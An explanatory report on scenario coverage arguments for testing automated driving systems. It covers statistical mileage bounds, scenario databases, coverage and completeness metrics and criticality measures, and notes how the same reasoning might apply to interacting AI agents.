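# Scenario Coverage Arguments for Testing Interacting AI Agents Before Deployment

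## What is a scenario coverage argument, and why does automated driving need one?

A scenario coverage argument is an argument that a system is safe enough to deploy because it has passed tests representing the situations it will meet in use. Engineers have developed such arguments furthest for automated driving, where the situations are traffic situations and many of the tests run in simulation. The same form of argument could in principle apply to groups of interacting AI agents, so its strengths and gaps matter outside the car industry too.

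### The terms, with one cut-in as the example

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle in place of a human. No such system drives everywhere, so each has an operational design domain, which is the stated conditions under which its makers designed it to work, such as motorways in daylight, without snow, at speeds up to 110 km/h.

Suppose a car with such a system is travelling in the right-hand lane of a motorway, and a second car, slightly ahead in the lane to the left, moves into the gap in front of it. Drivers call this a cut-in. It is an example of a scenario, which is a situation and how it develops over time, including the surroundings and what the other actors do. This scenario lasts from the second car's first sideways drift until the gap is comfortable again. All cut-ins together form a scenario category. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database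 for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) uses the same example and treats a category as a description of the event in words and a scenario as a description in numbers.

A concrete scenario has every parameter fixed, so engineers can run it as a test. For example, the automated car drives at 100 km/h and the other car at 80 km/h, the gap between them is 20 metres, the lane change takes three seconds and the road is dry. The gap shrinks by about 5.6 metres every second, so the cars would collide after 3.6 seconds if neither reacted. A gap of 40 metres would make a different, much milder concrete scenario in the same category.

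The number of concrete scenarios grows quickly with each added parameter. Ten values for each of the five parameters just named give 100,000 combinations, and adding a sixth, how hard the second car brakes afterwards, gives a million. Using ten values is a simplification, because speeds and distances are continuous. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, say that one reason to distrust coverage figures is that such divisions are arbitrary. De Gelder's team treats the number of concrete scenarios as virtually infinite, so no one can test them all.

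A multi-agent system has two or more AI agents that affect one another's inputs, choices or results. The cut-in becomes a small multi-agent system if software also drives the second car, because each car's braking then changes what the other perceives and does next. Vehicle testing usually focuses on a single car, the "ego vehicle", and treats other road users as part of its surroundings.

### Why driving alone cannot prove safety

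The alternative to scenario coverage is to put the cars on the road and count what goes wrong. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving that would take. Their benchmark was the record of human drivers in the United States, where crashes killed 32,719 people in 2013 over nearly three trillion miles, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

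The calculation starts from the best case, in which the test cars never cause a death. Let F be the probability of a fatal failure in any one mile, and assume that F stays constant and that one mile has no influence on the next. The probability of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − F)ⁿ. A developer with n clean miles wants to rule out, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is F or worse. That becomes possible once a system as bad as F would produce so clean a record only 5% of the time:

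(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

For small F, ln(1 − F) is close to −F, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is about 3/F. At that confidence, n miles without a failure therefore support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

With F at 1.09 per 100 million miles, the formula gives 275 million failure-free miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Even then, the developer would have shown only that the system is no worse than the average human driver.

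The required mileage depends on the standard of proof. Kalra and Paddock note that car makers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, and at that level the same formula gives 64 million miles. One death during the test raises the requirement at 95% confidence to roughly 435 million miles. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20%, rather than just setting an upper limit on it, would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. The same hundred cars would need about 400 years to cover that distance.

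Road testing before release can give useful evidence about ordinary crashes but not about deaths, which are too rare. Americans report 77 crash injuries and 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would bound the injury rate, and about 1.6 million miles without a crash would bound the crash rate. Google's test cars had already driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

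Zhao and colleagues point out that the assumptions of a constant failure rate and independent miles may not hold when developers update the software or the environment changes, though the model can still be a useful approximation. Strictly, miles driven before an update don't test the updated system. The benchmark also averages over all American roads and weather, so a system that drives only on motorways needs a motorway figure instead.

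Fleets have also grown since 2016. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency count of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States at the end of 2025. At the pace Kalra and Paddock assumed, that many cars would drive 275 million miles in about two months. But a fleet of that size exists only after someone has decided to deploy it, so its miles can't be used to justify that decision.

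### Five premises

Scenario-based testing gets around the shortage of miles by letting engineers create events instead of waiting for them. They can run thousands of cut-ins in a simulator, with gaps ranging from generous to alarmingly small. Zhao and colleagues compare road driving to random testing, an old method of software testing, because scenarios come up as often as they do in actual use. They compare scenario-based testing to another old method, partition testing, in which testers divide the possible inputs into groups and pick cases from each, hoping that failures cluster in groups they can recognise.

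Miles driven on public roads are real by definition, and over enough of them the mix of events comes out right without anyone having to describe it. A set of chosen tests isn't automatically realistic or representative, so the person making the argument has to establish both through five premises.

1. **The description of the domain of use is correct.** The operational design domain, as written down, matches the conditions the system will actually meet. If the motorway has roadworks with narrowed lanes and the description omits them, the tests that follow from it will omit them too.

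2. **The scenario categories include everything that matters in that domain.** Cut-ins are on the list, and so are braking lead vehicles, merging lorries, lost cargo and the occasional driver going the wrong way.

3. **Testers ran enough concrete scenarios in each category, dangerous ones included.** A thousand cut-ins with a 60-metre gap reveal little about a gap of 10 metres on a wet road.

4. **Simulated verdicts hold in reality.** When the simulated car brakes in time, the real car would also brake in time, with its real sensors, tyres and delays.

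5. **The results bound the risk in operation.** It is possible to get from "the system passed these tests" to a statement about how often it will cause harm in use. That step requires the operational profile, meaning the probability with which each scenario occurs in actual use, and some account of the failures that testing missed.

The conclusion needs all five, so success with one does not make up for failure with another. The second and third are especially easy to confuse. Coverage is the measured share of a listed set of situations that the collected or tested scenarios represent, while completeness is whether the list contains everything that matters. Ten thousand well-spread cut-ins may cover their category very well and still leave the lost cargo untested.

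The fifth premise is the easiest to overlook when the coverage figure is high. Zhao and colleagues argue that even 100% coverage by some criterion leaves the residual risk (the probability of failure in use that remains after testing and repair) unknown. Coverage measures which parts of the space of possible situations the tests have visited, but not how often those parts occur on the road or what would have happened at the untested points in between. Kalra and Paddock's bound does give a failure rate, although it requires an impractical number of test miles.

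### Who asks for such arguments

The main international demand comes from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body of the UN Economic Commission for Europe. One of its working groups developed the New Assessment/Test Method, which combines a library of scenarios with five pillars: simulation, closed-track tests, open-road tests, an audit of the manufacturer, and monitoring after release. The French transport ministry summarises the method in *Use of scenarios to demonstrate the safety of automated road transport systems* (DGITM, 2023).

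The UN text describes coverage as "considered cases out of total cases" and says the catalogue should include reasonably foreseeable unsafe behaviour by other road users, such as wrong-way driving. This bears on the second premise. For the fourth, DGITM recommends comparing simulated and real runs of the same scenario, probably on a smaller but still representative subset, since no track could repeat everything a simulator can run. It also favours drawing test parameters at random, so that developers cannot tune a system to a known set of cases. Monitoring in service then adds new scenarios to the library, which implies that the first list will be incomplete.

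ISO 34502 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) sets out a more detailed process for limited-access highways, where cut-ins typically occur. Engineers state the safety objectives, specify the relevant scenario space, identify the factors that make harm more likely or more severe, and derive a representative set of tests "to argue a sufficient coverage" of that space. One possible objective is to prevent every accident that a competent and careful human driver would prevent. The standard does not cover misuse, cybersecurity or the interface between the system and its user, so an argument based on it alone would be incomplete even for these highways.

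ISO 34505:2025 covers how to turn scenarios into test cases by adding pass or fail criteria, a test platform and a procedure. Its criteria for evaluating test cases include the frequency, criticality and complexity of a scenario (ISO, 2025). After the tests, engineers also have to assess whether the simulation was valid and how exposed real traffic is to the case. These checks correspond to the fourth and fifth premises. According to the contents pages, the standard sets requirements for both checks but gives only recommendations on the coverage that the executed tests achieved.

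The UN's binding rules are newer, and in early December 2026 they are close to taking effect. The World Forum adopted identical texts on 24 June 2026, one under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals and one under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China and has no mutual recognition. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules would enter into force in roughly a month, but the formal timetable for the 1958 version is longer. A notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gave the parties six months to object to draft Regulation No. 185. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, it counts as adopted and enters into force at the end of that period, in late January 2027. Under the 1998 agreement, each signatory is expected to start bringing some or all of the text into its own law,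 according to a US government notice in the Federal Register.

Manufacturers will have to run an audited safety management system, show that their test environments are credible, monitor their vehicles after release, and demonstrate that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. They will make this last demonstration in a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, describes as a structured argument from evidence rather than a single fixed performance metric. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists virtual, track and real-world testing among the duties in the 1998 version. A scenario coverage argument would thus be one part of the safety case, alongside the audit and the monitoring. How regulators will judge that part is still partly open, because the responsible UN working party was reviewing a guidance and interpretation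 document for the new rules in September 2026.

### The attraction for evaluators of AI agents

Testing interacting AI agents before release involves versions of the same three difficulties. First, the failures that matter most may be rare. If a group of purchasing agents makes a ruinous deal once in 100,000 negotiations, then by the bound derived above, testers would need about 300,000 negotiations without such a deal to rule out a rate that high at 95% confidence. Second, there are too many situations to list, because each agent's next move depends on what the others have just done. If four agents can each open in ten ways, there are 10,000 possible openings before any of them has replied. Third, a realistic field trial puts other people's money, data or systems at risk while the evidence is still coming in.

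## How are driving scenarios collected, and how is their coverage counted?

Engineers collect scenarios from recordings of ordinary traffic, from crash records, and from experts who think through what could happen. Recordings need the most processing, because they contain hours of positions and speeds with no labels marking where a cut-in begins. Much of the published method comes from TNO, a Dutch research organisation that maintains the StreetWise scenario database, and particularly from studies led by TNO's Erwin de Gelder.

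### From recorded traffic to a database

*Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (De Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues, 2024) describes how StreetWise collects driving data. A car with cameras and radar drives on public roads, and its software combines the signals into a list of objects. Each object has an identity number, a type such as lorry or pedestrian, and a position, speed and heading relative to the recording car. StreetWise stores this list instead of the raw sensor data, which would take up about a hundred times more space. Engineers can use the car's time-stamped satellite position to look up the road layout on a map and the weather in meteorological records. Drones and roadside cameras can also record trajectories, and any vehicle in their view can then serve as the ego vehicle.

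Software next labels what each vehicle is doing. De Gelder, Manders and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Scenario Mining for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, give exact rules for this. They class a vehicle as accelerating, decelerating or cruising at every moment. The software samples the vehicle's speed a hundred times a second and compares each value with the lowest speed of the preceding second. Roughly, an acceleration begins when the speed is at least 0.1 metres per second above that minimum, provided the vehicle gains more than 1 metre per second over the whole manoeuvre. Comparing speeds over a full second keeps sensor noise from producing false accelerations. The ego vehicle is changing lane if its distance to the lane markings jumps by more than a metre between two samples, because the line that was on its left is now on its right.

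A scenario category then becomes a search pattern. The 2020 study defines a cut-in as two consecutive combinations of labels. In both, the ego vehicle keeps its lane on a motorway while another vehicle changes lane, to either side. In the second, the other vehicle has also become the leader, meaning the nearest vehicle ahead in the ego vehicle's lane and within a set time gap. The software looks for moments when all the labels in a combination hold, and it reports a cut-in where the second combination directly follows the first. Adding a category requires only a new pattern, as long as the necessary labels exist.

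In four hours of driving, mostly on motorways, the search found 33 of 36 cut-ins and reported three that had not occurred. It also found 18 of 19 cases of overtaking before a lane change, with no false reports. The errors came from the sensors. In one of the four misses, another vehicle blocked the view, and in the other three, the vehicle emerged from a blind spot. A car that appears from a blind spot may well be cutting in closely, so the missing scenarios could be more dangerous than average.

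The software also tags the scenarios it finds. "Actor at left", for example, means a vehicle on the left keeps the ego vehicle from moving left. StreetWise arranges its tags in trees, where "changing lane" branches into left, right and double lane changes, so engineers can define a category as broadly or narrowly as they need. Finally, the software fits curves to the trajectories and keeps a few parameters for each scenario, such as the speeds, the gap and the duration of the lane change. The values from many cut-ins form a probability distribution, from which engineers can draw test cases that no one has recorded. The number of cut-ins per hour of driving gives their exposure, or how often a vehicle is likely to meet one.

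This kind of search works on very large data sets. *Scenario Extraction from a Large Real-World Dataset* (2023) describes how a similar sequence of cleaning, tagging and searching extracted 215,090 scenarios in just three categories from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of real driving data.

Replaying recorded scenarios unchanged is often a poor way to test driving software. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, give the example of a car that changes lane into a gap between two others. Suppose this test shows that one software version keeps too little distance. A later, more cautious version might stay in its lane, so the same test would not show how it changes lane. Developers therefore need new test cases for each version, and high coverage in the recordings does not guarantee high coverage in the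 tests.

### What crash records and experts add

Crash records document situations that ended in harm, which are rare in ordinary driving data, and often include the conditions and the injuries. Euro NCAP, the European consumer testing programme, has traditionally relied heavily on accident research to choose its scenarios, according to de Gelder and colleagues' StreetWise report. But most recorded crashes involved human drivers, and software may fail in different situations. Crash records also omit the times when the same situation ended without harm, so they are not enough on their own to estimate how risky it is.

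Experts can describe events that no one has recorded. Guidance from the University of York, *1.1.3 Defining operating scenarios*, lists expert knowledge as a possible source of scenarios. It recommends including unexpected but predictable situations, such as impaired vision, objects that do not belong on the road, and brakes or steering that respond poorly. But outsiders can't easily check such lists. Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein (2024), in *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts*, make this criticism of expert collections and of catalogues of crash types, because neither comes with a formal record of the assumptions and reasoning behind it.

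Driving data have the opposite problem. Each recorded scenario is realistic, but rare ones take a very long time to turn up. The StreetWise report says it is not uncommon to meet a scenario for the first time after millions of kilometres. TNO therefore combines data with expert knowledge. It grades each scenario category on a five-level scale, from an event that someone has noticed or imagined to a stable definition with accurate statistics. In 2024 StreetWise could automatically detect scenarios from dozens of categories, but not from a substantial portion of those TNO had described on paper.

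### Four coverage metrics

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp propose four coverage metrics. The tag-based metric measures how well the collected scenarios represent the operational design domain. The other three, based on time, on actors, and on actors over time, measure how much of the recorded traffic the scenarios account for.

For tag-based coverage, let N(L, C) be the number of scenarios in category C that carry tag L, and let n be the number that engineers want for every pair of tag and category. Then:

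Coverage_tag(n) = Σ_L Σ_C min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

Take two tags, two categories and n = 10, with these invented counts:

| | Cut-in | Lead vehicle braking |
|---|---|---|
| Lorry present | 10 | 25 |
| Vehicle alongside on the left | 4 | 0 |

The minimum caps each count at 10, so the sum is 10 + 10 + 4 + 0 = 24 out of a possible 40, or 60% coverage. The 15 surplus scenarios with a lorry and a braking leader do not make up for the empty cell. The same counts give 75% coverage at n = 1 and 39% at n = 25.

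Time-based coverage uses M(t), the number of scenarios in progress at time t, and |T|, the number of recorded time instants:

Coverage_time(n) = Σ_t min(n, M(t)) / (n × |T|)

At n = 1, this is the share of moments that fall within at least one scenario. At a higher n, a moment counts fully only when several scenarios overlap, such as when the car ahead brakes while another overtakes.

For actor-based coverage, engineers first decide which road users are relevant, for example all those that came within 50 metres of the ego vehicle. If A is the set of relevant actors and B the set of actors that take part in at least one scenario, then:

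Coverage_actor = |A ∩ B| / |A|

A lorry may drive next to the ego vehicle for 20 seconds and take part in a scenario for only five of them. Actor-based coverage counts it in full. Actor-over-time coverage gives it a score of 25%, and then averages such scores over all relevant actors:

Coverage_actor,time = (1/|A|) Σ_a (1/|T_a|) Σ_t min(1, K(a, t))

In this formula, T_a is the set of times at which actor a is relevant, the inner sum runs over those times, and K(a, t) is the number of scenarios that include actor a at time t.

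### The HighD experiment

The three researchers tried the metrics on HighD, a set of drone recordings from six locations on German motorways that covers more than 40,000 kilometres of driving. They treated each vehicle as the ego vehicle once, leaving out those with very short trajectories, which produced 109,986 data sets. Their software found over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories of very unequal size. Scenarios with a lead vehicle cruising ahead accounted for 102,308 of them, cut-ins for 2,992 and merges into an occupied lane for 819.

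Tag-based coverage with 18 tags was 100% at n = 10, but the rarest pair had only 12 examples. In these, the ego vehicle changed lane with a vehicle behind it while a nearby vehicle was changing lane to the right. At n = 100, coverage was complete only for some of the tags. The tags describe only vehicle types, positions, relative speeds and manoeuvres, not rain, darkness or roadworks, so a database with no bad weather could also score 100%.

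Time-based coverage was about 75% at n = 1. In the remaining quarter of the time instants, either no vehicle's activity matched any of the ten categories or no other vehicle was present. The researchers note that adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would raise coverage to 100%.

That change would need no new recordings or tests, which shows how much a coverage percentage depends on the choice of categories. In a more extreme case the researchers give, the only two categories are driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere. Time-based coverage would then be 100%, even though the database might contain nothing about what the other vehicles did. False detections can also raise the figure, because a cut-in that never happened still counts as several seconds of covered recording. The 75% was arguably more useful than the 100% would have been, because it gave engineers a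 reason to check whether the missing quarter was empty road or something the categories didn't name.

Actor-based coverage revealed more specific gaps. It was complete for vehicles within 10 metres ahead in the ego vehicle's lane, but at greater distances the scenarios missed vehicles in front of the lead vehicle, especially in traffic jams. Coverage fell substantially when the researchers included the area behind the ego vehicle, because only one of the ten categories gives a main role to a vehicle that stays there throughout.

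Raising one of these figures can lower another. Engineers may need to add many rare categories to account for all the recorded traffic, and finding n examples for every tag in each of those categories is hard. The paper does not specify how high any of the figures should be.

### Arguing that the list is complete

None of the four metrics can show that the list of categories is complete. Glasmacher and colleagues treat a list as either complete or incomplete for a particular use.

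Engineers argue that the list of categories, with their definitions and relations, is complete. They lay out the argument in goal structuring notation, a type of diagram used in safety engineering. They put the completeness claim at the top, break it down into smaller claims that would together establish it, and then break those down further. At each step they try to prove a counter-hypothesis, for example that the list of basic interactions between two road users has gaps. If they can generate all meaningful combinations of a set of properties, and each combination corresponds to a category, that is evidence against the counter-hypothesis. They also look for evidence by searching recordings for a moment that no category fits.

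The researchers tried one branch of this argument on inD, which contains 13,499 trajectories that drones recorded at four urban intersections in Germany. They found 59,253 basic scenarios, with at least one in every second of the data. They required every category to be defined positively, because a catch-all such as "non-vehicle" would include unknown objects and hide the gap. By that standard, the "no leading vehicle" category in the HighD example would need its own justification.

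This is stronger evidence than a 100% figure alone, but it applies only to the four intersections. The researchers call the data set far from complete for any reasonable domain. They considered only how road users move and left out anything that might confuse a sensor. A complete list can also become incomplete, for instance when a new type of road user appears.

### Estimating what remains unseen

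Hauer and colleagues treat completeness as a statistical problem. They compare scenario types to the football stickers people collect during a world championship, a standard example of the coupon collector's problem. Given the probability of each sticker, one can calculate how many a collector has to buy to be, say, 99% sure of having them all.

Unlike the sticker collector, engineers don't know how many types exist, in their case types of scenario. Hauer's team therefore adds one hypothetical type to the known ones and gives it a probability p. It scales the other probabilities down so the total stays 1, then simulates many random collections to find S, the number of samples needed for a 99% chance of including every type. If engineers have collected more than S samples without finding a new type, they can conclude that a missing type with probability p or higher probably doesn't exist.

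In one invented example, engineers have 50,000 samples of 45 types. For p = 0.0001, the simulation gives S = 46,561, which is below 50,000, so the list passes. For p = 0.00001, it gives S = 512,982, so the engineers have to keep collecting samples.

The number of known types hardly affects S when the hypothetical type is much rarer than all of them. With 15 known types instead of 45, the first figure is 45,930. For such a rare type, S approximately solves (1 − p)^S = 0.01, which gives about 4.6/p, or 46,050 samples. The bound on failure-free miles uses the same calculation, with a fatal failure in place of an unseen scenario type and 95% confidence instead of 99%. For the rarer type, the formula gives about 460,500, somewhat below the simulated figure.

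Whether a scenario type with a probability of 0.00001 is negligible depends on the size of the fleet. If a vehicle goes through one scenario a minute, it would meet such a type about once in 1,700 hours. A fleet of 8,000 robotaxis would meet it almost five times an hour. The method limits how common a missing type can be, but not how dangerous it is.

Its assumptions are demanding too. The samples must be independent, but successive scenarios from one drive through a traffic jam are not. Someone has to choose p in advance. Most importantly, the recordings must come from the conditions in which the system will operate. Hauer's team points out that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios that are common in the mountains.

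### Objections to the first two premises

The first two premises are that the domain description is correct and that the list of categories is complete. Critics can object to how engineers divide up parameters, which tags they choose, and which domain they describe.

Coverage depends on how testers divide each parameter's range into bins, and that choice is arbitrary. Suppose gaps of up to 60 metres matter in a cut-in, and testers have tried gaps of 15, 35 and 55 metres. If they divide the range into three bins of 20 metres, coverage is 100%. If they use six bins of 10 metres, the same tests cover 50%. Combining parameters makes the problem much worse. With five parameters and ten bins for each, ten well-chosen tests can cover 100% of the bins when each parameter is counted separately, but only 0.01% of the 100,000 combinations.

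Some researchers do count each parameter on its own. De Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe one such metric in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*. It would not reveal that short gaps and wet roads never occurred together. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar criticism, that two common ways to choose parameter values (equivalence classes and combinatorial testing) lack a systematic way to determine meaningful coverage.

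Coverage can also be measured without bins. The 2025 review describes a method, also by Glasmacher and colleagues, that draws an ellipsoid around each scenario in the space of possible parameter values, so that the scenario also covers its close neighbours. Coverage is the combined volume of the ellipsoids divided by an estimate of the maximum volume they could cover. But someone still has to decide how far a neighbourhood extends, the estimate assumes a particular growth curve, and the figure reaches 100% only with infinite data. Tag-based coverage also uses cut-offs. In the HighD experiment, for example, a vehicle counted as "slower" only if it was more than 5 metres per second slower than the ego vehicle.

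Hauer's team offers a better justification, which is to base test cases on a theory of where failures occur, such as at the extremes of a range. Without such a theory, they say, there is no general proof that dividing up the possibilities works better than random testing. The objection seems right when coverage is used as an absolute measure of how much testing is enough, but engineers can still use fixed bins to compare two databases or find empty regions.

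People choose the tags, so the tags reflect human assumptions about what matters, but software may react to things that a human driver would ignore. The 2025 review gives the example of the colour of the vehicle in front, which is irrelevant for a system without a camera but may matter for a system with one. The StreetWise report describes a more general mismatch. Engineers write requirements using concepts such as "pedestrian", while a neural network that detects pedestrians works on patterns of pixels.

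Alternatively, software can group the recordings by similarity. Hauer's team notes that the number of groups then depends on how the software measures similarity, and that certification authorities may find the groups hard to interpret. Other researchers measure neuron coverage, the share of a neural network's neurons that the tests activate. This needs no tags, but a percentage of neurons is even harder to relate to events on the road.

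Time-based and actor-based coverage are a more practical answer because they can reveal moments and vehicles that fit no category. But they apply only to what was recorded, and StreetWise's object lists no longer include the camera images. TNO intends the method for testing a vehicle's control and decision logic, so perception problems need separate tests.

A vehicle's target operational domain is the set of conditions it actually meets, which may differ from the domain it was designed for. The StreetWise report identifies two dangerous kinds of mismatch, in which the vehicle meets either known conditions that its makers did not design for or conditions that nobody has described. The report adds that developers typically specify environmental conditions based on what the system can handle rather than what it will encounter.

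TNO proposes recording traffic in the area where the vehicle will operate, building the description of the domain from those scenarios, and continuing to monitor after release. This should reduce the mismatch, but recording may still miss rare conditions. According to the StreetWise report, it is practically impossible for one organisation to collect a sufficiently complete set of scenarios for a domain that spans several EU countries. The EU-funded SUNRISE project is therefore developing a way to search several organisations' databases together. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp leave it to future research to measure how much of the real domain the designed one includes.

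Developers can also make the domain smaller. Schäfer and Cichon (2025) write in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* that the step from a description of the domain to concrete tests "remains unstructured, and completeness is theoretical". They divide the domain into very small parts and derive tests for each. Their demonstration uses a shunting locomotive, which can only move along its track, so it offers little evidence that the approach would work on a city street.

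### Current practice

Coverage is now one of several measures that engineers apply to scenarios. De Gelder and colleagues' 2025 review sorts them into six types:

| Type of metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether a scenario's description contains all the necessary information |
| Criticality | How much risk or challenge a scenario involves |
| Coverage | How well a set of scenarios represents the domain |
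| Diversity or dissimilarity | How much scenarios differ from one another |
| Exposure | How likely a vehicle is to encounter a scenario |
| Complexity | How hard a scenario is for a driver or a driving system |

In this table, completeness mainly refers to how fully a single scenario is described, such as whether the description includes every vehicle's speed. This is narrower than the completeness of a list of categories. The review found that the literature discusses completeness the least of the six.

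In SUNRISE's safety assurance framework, engineers can use coverage metrics to choose tests and build the safety case, and auditors can use them to check how the manufacturer derived its tests. According to the review, they should not rely on the absolute values, because low coverage may reveal a real gap or may reflect a combination that never occurs, such as rain inside a tunnel. Making a set of scenarios more diverse can also make it less representative of ordinary driving, because it may then contain too many rare events.

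Companies also use the concept. Nuro's *SeniorStaff Systems Engineer*, a job advertisement from the American developer of self-driving technology, mentions a scenario coverage programme with a hierarchical scenario space and algorithms for evaluating coverage. The job includes developing statistical models for both randomly and non-randomly sampled tests. An advertisement is weak evidence of what a company does, but the distinction between the two kinds of test is important because the share of hand-picked tests a system passes is not its success rate on the road.

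*Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026) describes how Nuro validates its operational design domain. One example is a synthetic scene generated from a plain-language description to fill a gap in coverage. This helps only if someone has already identified the gap and the scene is realistic enough.

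## How is a dangerous driving scenario recognised?

Engineers who search traffic recordings can find thousands of cut-ins, most of them harmless. To pick out the dangerous ones, they compute a criticality metric, a number that measures how close a situation came to harm. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) defines criticality as the combined risk to everyone involved if the situation continues. It assesses 43 metrics, most of which measure only one aspect of that risk, such as the time left before a collision or the braking needed to avoid it.

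### Three metrics

Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second. Time to collision (TTC) is the time until the two would touch. If both keep their speed and heading, it is the gap d divided by the closing speed Δv:

TTC = d / Δv = 30 / 10 = 3 s

If the gap is not closing, TTC is infinite.

Required deceleration is the constant braking that would just prevent contact. A driver who brakes at a rate a needs Δv/a seconds to match the speed of the car ahead. The closing speed averages Δv/2 over that time, so the gap shrinks by Δv²/(2a). Setting this equal to d gives:

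a_req = Δv² / (2d) = 100 / 60 ≈ 1.7 m/s²

This is mild braking for a car that can decelerate at 8 m/s². Dividing the required deceleration by the available deceleration gives the brake threat number, here about 0.2. On ice, the same car might reach only 1.5 m/s². The number would then be 1.1, and braking alone could not prevent the collision. The formula also leaves out reaction time. If the driver does nothing for one second, the gap falls to 20 metres and the required deceleration rises to 2.5 m/s². After two seconds, it is 5 m/s².

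Post-encroachment time (PET) applies where paths cross. It is the time between the first road user leaving the shared area and the second one entering it:

PET = t_entry(second) − t_exit(first)

If a cyclist clears the crossing point at 12.0 seconds and a car reaches it at 12.8 seconds, the post-encroachment time (PET) is 0.8 seconds. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) points out that engineers know this value only after the event, so it can't serve as a warning.

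### When metrics disagree

Now suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) approaches a stationary queue 105 metres ahead. Its TTC is 3.5 seconds, slightly longer than the 3 seconds in the first example, but its required deceleration is 900/210, or about 4.3 m/s², roughly two and a half times as much. The first situation is therefore more dangerous by TTC but less dangerous by required deceleration. The rankings differ because a_req equals Δv / (2 × TTC), so at the same TTC a faster approach always needs harder braking.

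Metrics can disagree sharply about which pedestrians are in critical situations. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared several metrics on simulated accidents. TTC identified only 3% of the critical pedestrians, although 99% of its alarms were correct. Time to accident, which is the TTC at the moment someone begins to take evasive action, identified 97% of them, but only 9% of its alarms were correct. No standard definition of "critical" exists, so the researchers had to compute the labels themselves, and the exact percentages depend on the definition they chose.

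A metric can also mislead when its inputs come from the driving software's perception. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that reported a vehicle ahead for 19 seconds when nothing was there. The time to collision (TTC) with this nonexistent vehicle ranged from 3 to 7 seconds, but the actual problem was unnecessary braking.

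### What the other driver might do next

Most metrics depend on a prediction of how the other road user will move, and the assumptions vary widely:

| Metric | Assumption about the other road user |
|---|---|
| TTC, usual form | Keeps the same speed and heading |
| Required deceleration, simplest form | Keeps the same speed |
| Potential time to collision | Brakes at a constant rate |
| Worst time to collision | Makes whichever possible move leads to the earliest collision |
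| Collision probability from random simulation | Makes one of many possible moves, some likelier than others |
| PET | None, because the calculation uses only what happened |

If one car tailgates another, 10 metres behind and at exactly the same speed, the time to collision (TTC) is infinite and the required deceleration is zero. But if the front car could brake at 8 m/s² while the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s², they could touch after 1.4 seconds.

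Assuming the worst can make harmless situations look dangerous, because almost any two cars passing each other could collide if both drivers steered badly enough. Westhofen et al. reject worst time to collision for one intersection task because it could not sufficiently distinguish harmless passing from close encounters.

### Choosing a metric for a purpose

Westhofen and colleagues judge a metric by several properties. It is valid if it closely tracks the actual probability and severity of an accident, and reliable if a small change in danger changes its value only slightly. Once engineers set a threshold, they can also measure the metric's sensitivity (the share of critical situations it identifies) and specificity (the share of uncritical situations it classifies as uncritical).

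The purpose determines which property matters most. An engineer filtering a large database needs high sensitivity and can tolerate false alarms, because a later step can remove them. Software that plans a car's movements may also need high specificity. A threshold that suits one purpose can fail for another. For example, engineers have accepted a threshold of 0.4 seconds before the last possible moment to brake for choosing braking as an emergency manoeuvre, but it might miss too many critical scenarios in a database.

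The review proposes a five-step process for selecting a metric. Engineers list the requirements of their application, rank them by importance, and determine the properties of each available metric. They then discard every metric that fails the most important requirement, and repeat this for each remaining requirement in order of importance. If no metric meets every requirement, they have to relax the requirements, find more metrics, or conclude that no suitable one exists.

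The reviewers demonstrate the process on a left turn across oncoming traffic. They drop time to collision early because it is infinite in many of these scenes, even when the cars pass very close to each other. This happens because a simple motion model rarely predicts that two cars on crossing paths will reach the same point at exactly the same moment. The 14 remaining metrics include post-encroachment time, required deceleration and the brake threat number.

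This procedure makes the reasons for a choice easy to inspect, but the ratings rest largely on the reviewers' judgement, since they found no published evidence for many of the properties. Salah and colleagues conclude that no single metric is valid everywhere. For crossing and turning traffic, they recommend a two-dimensional TTC, which predicts when the outlines of the two vehicles would overlap. One study they cite found that one-dimensional TTC can differ from the two-dimensional version by roughly 20%, even at values below 1.5 seconds.

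### Searching for critical scenarios

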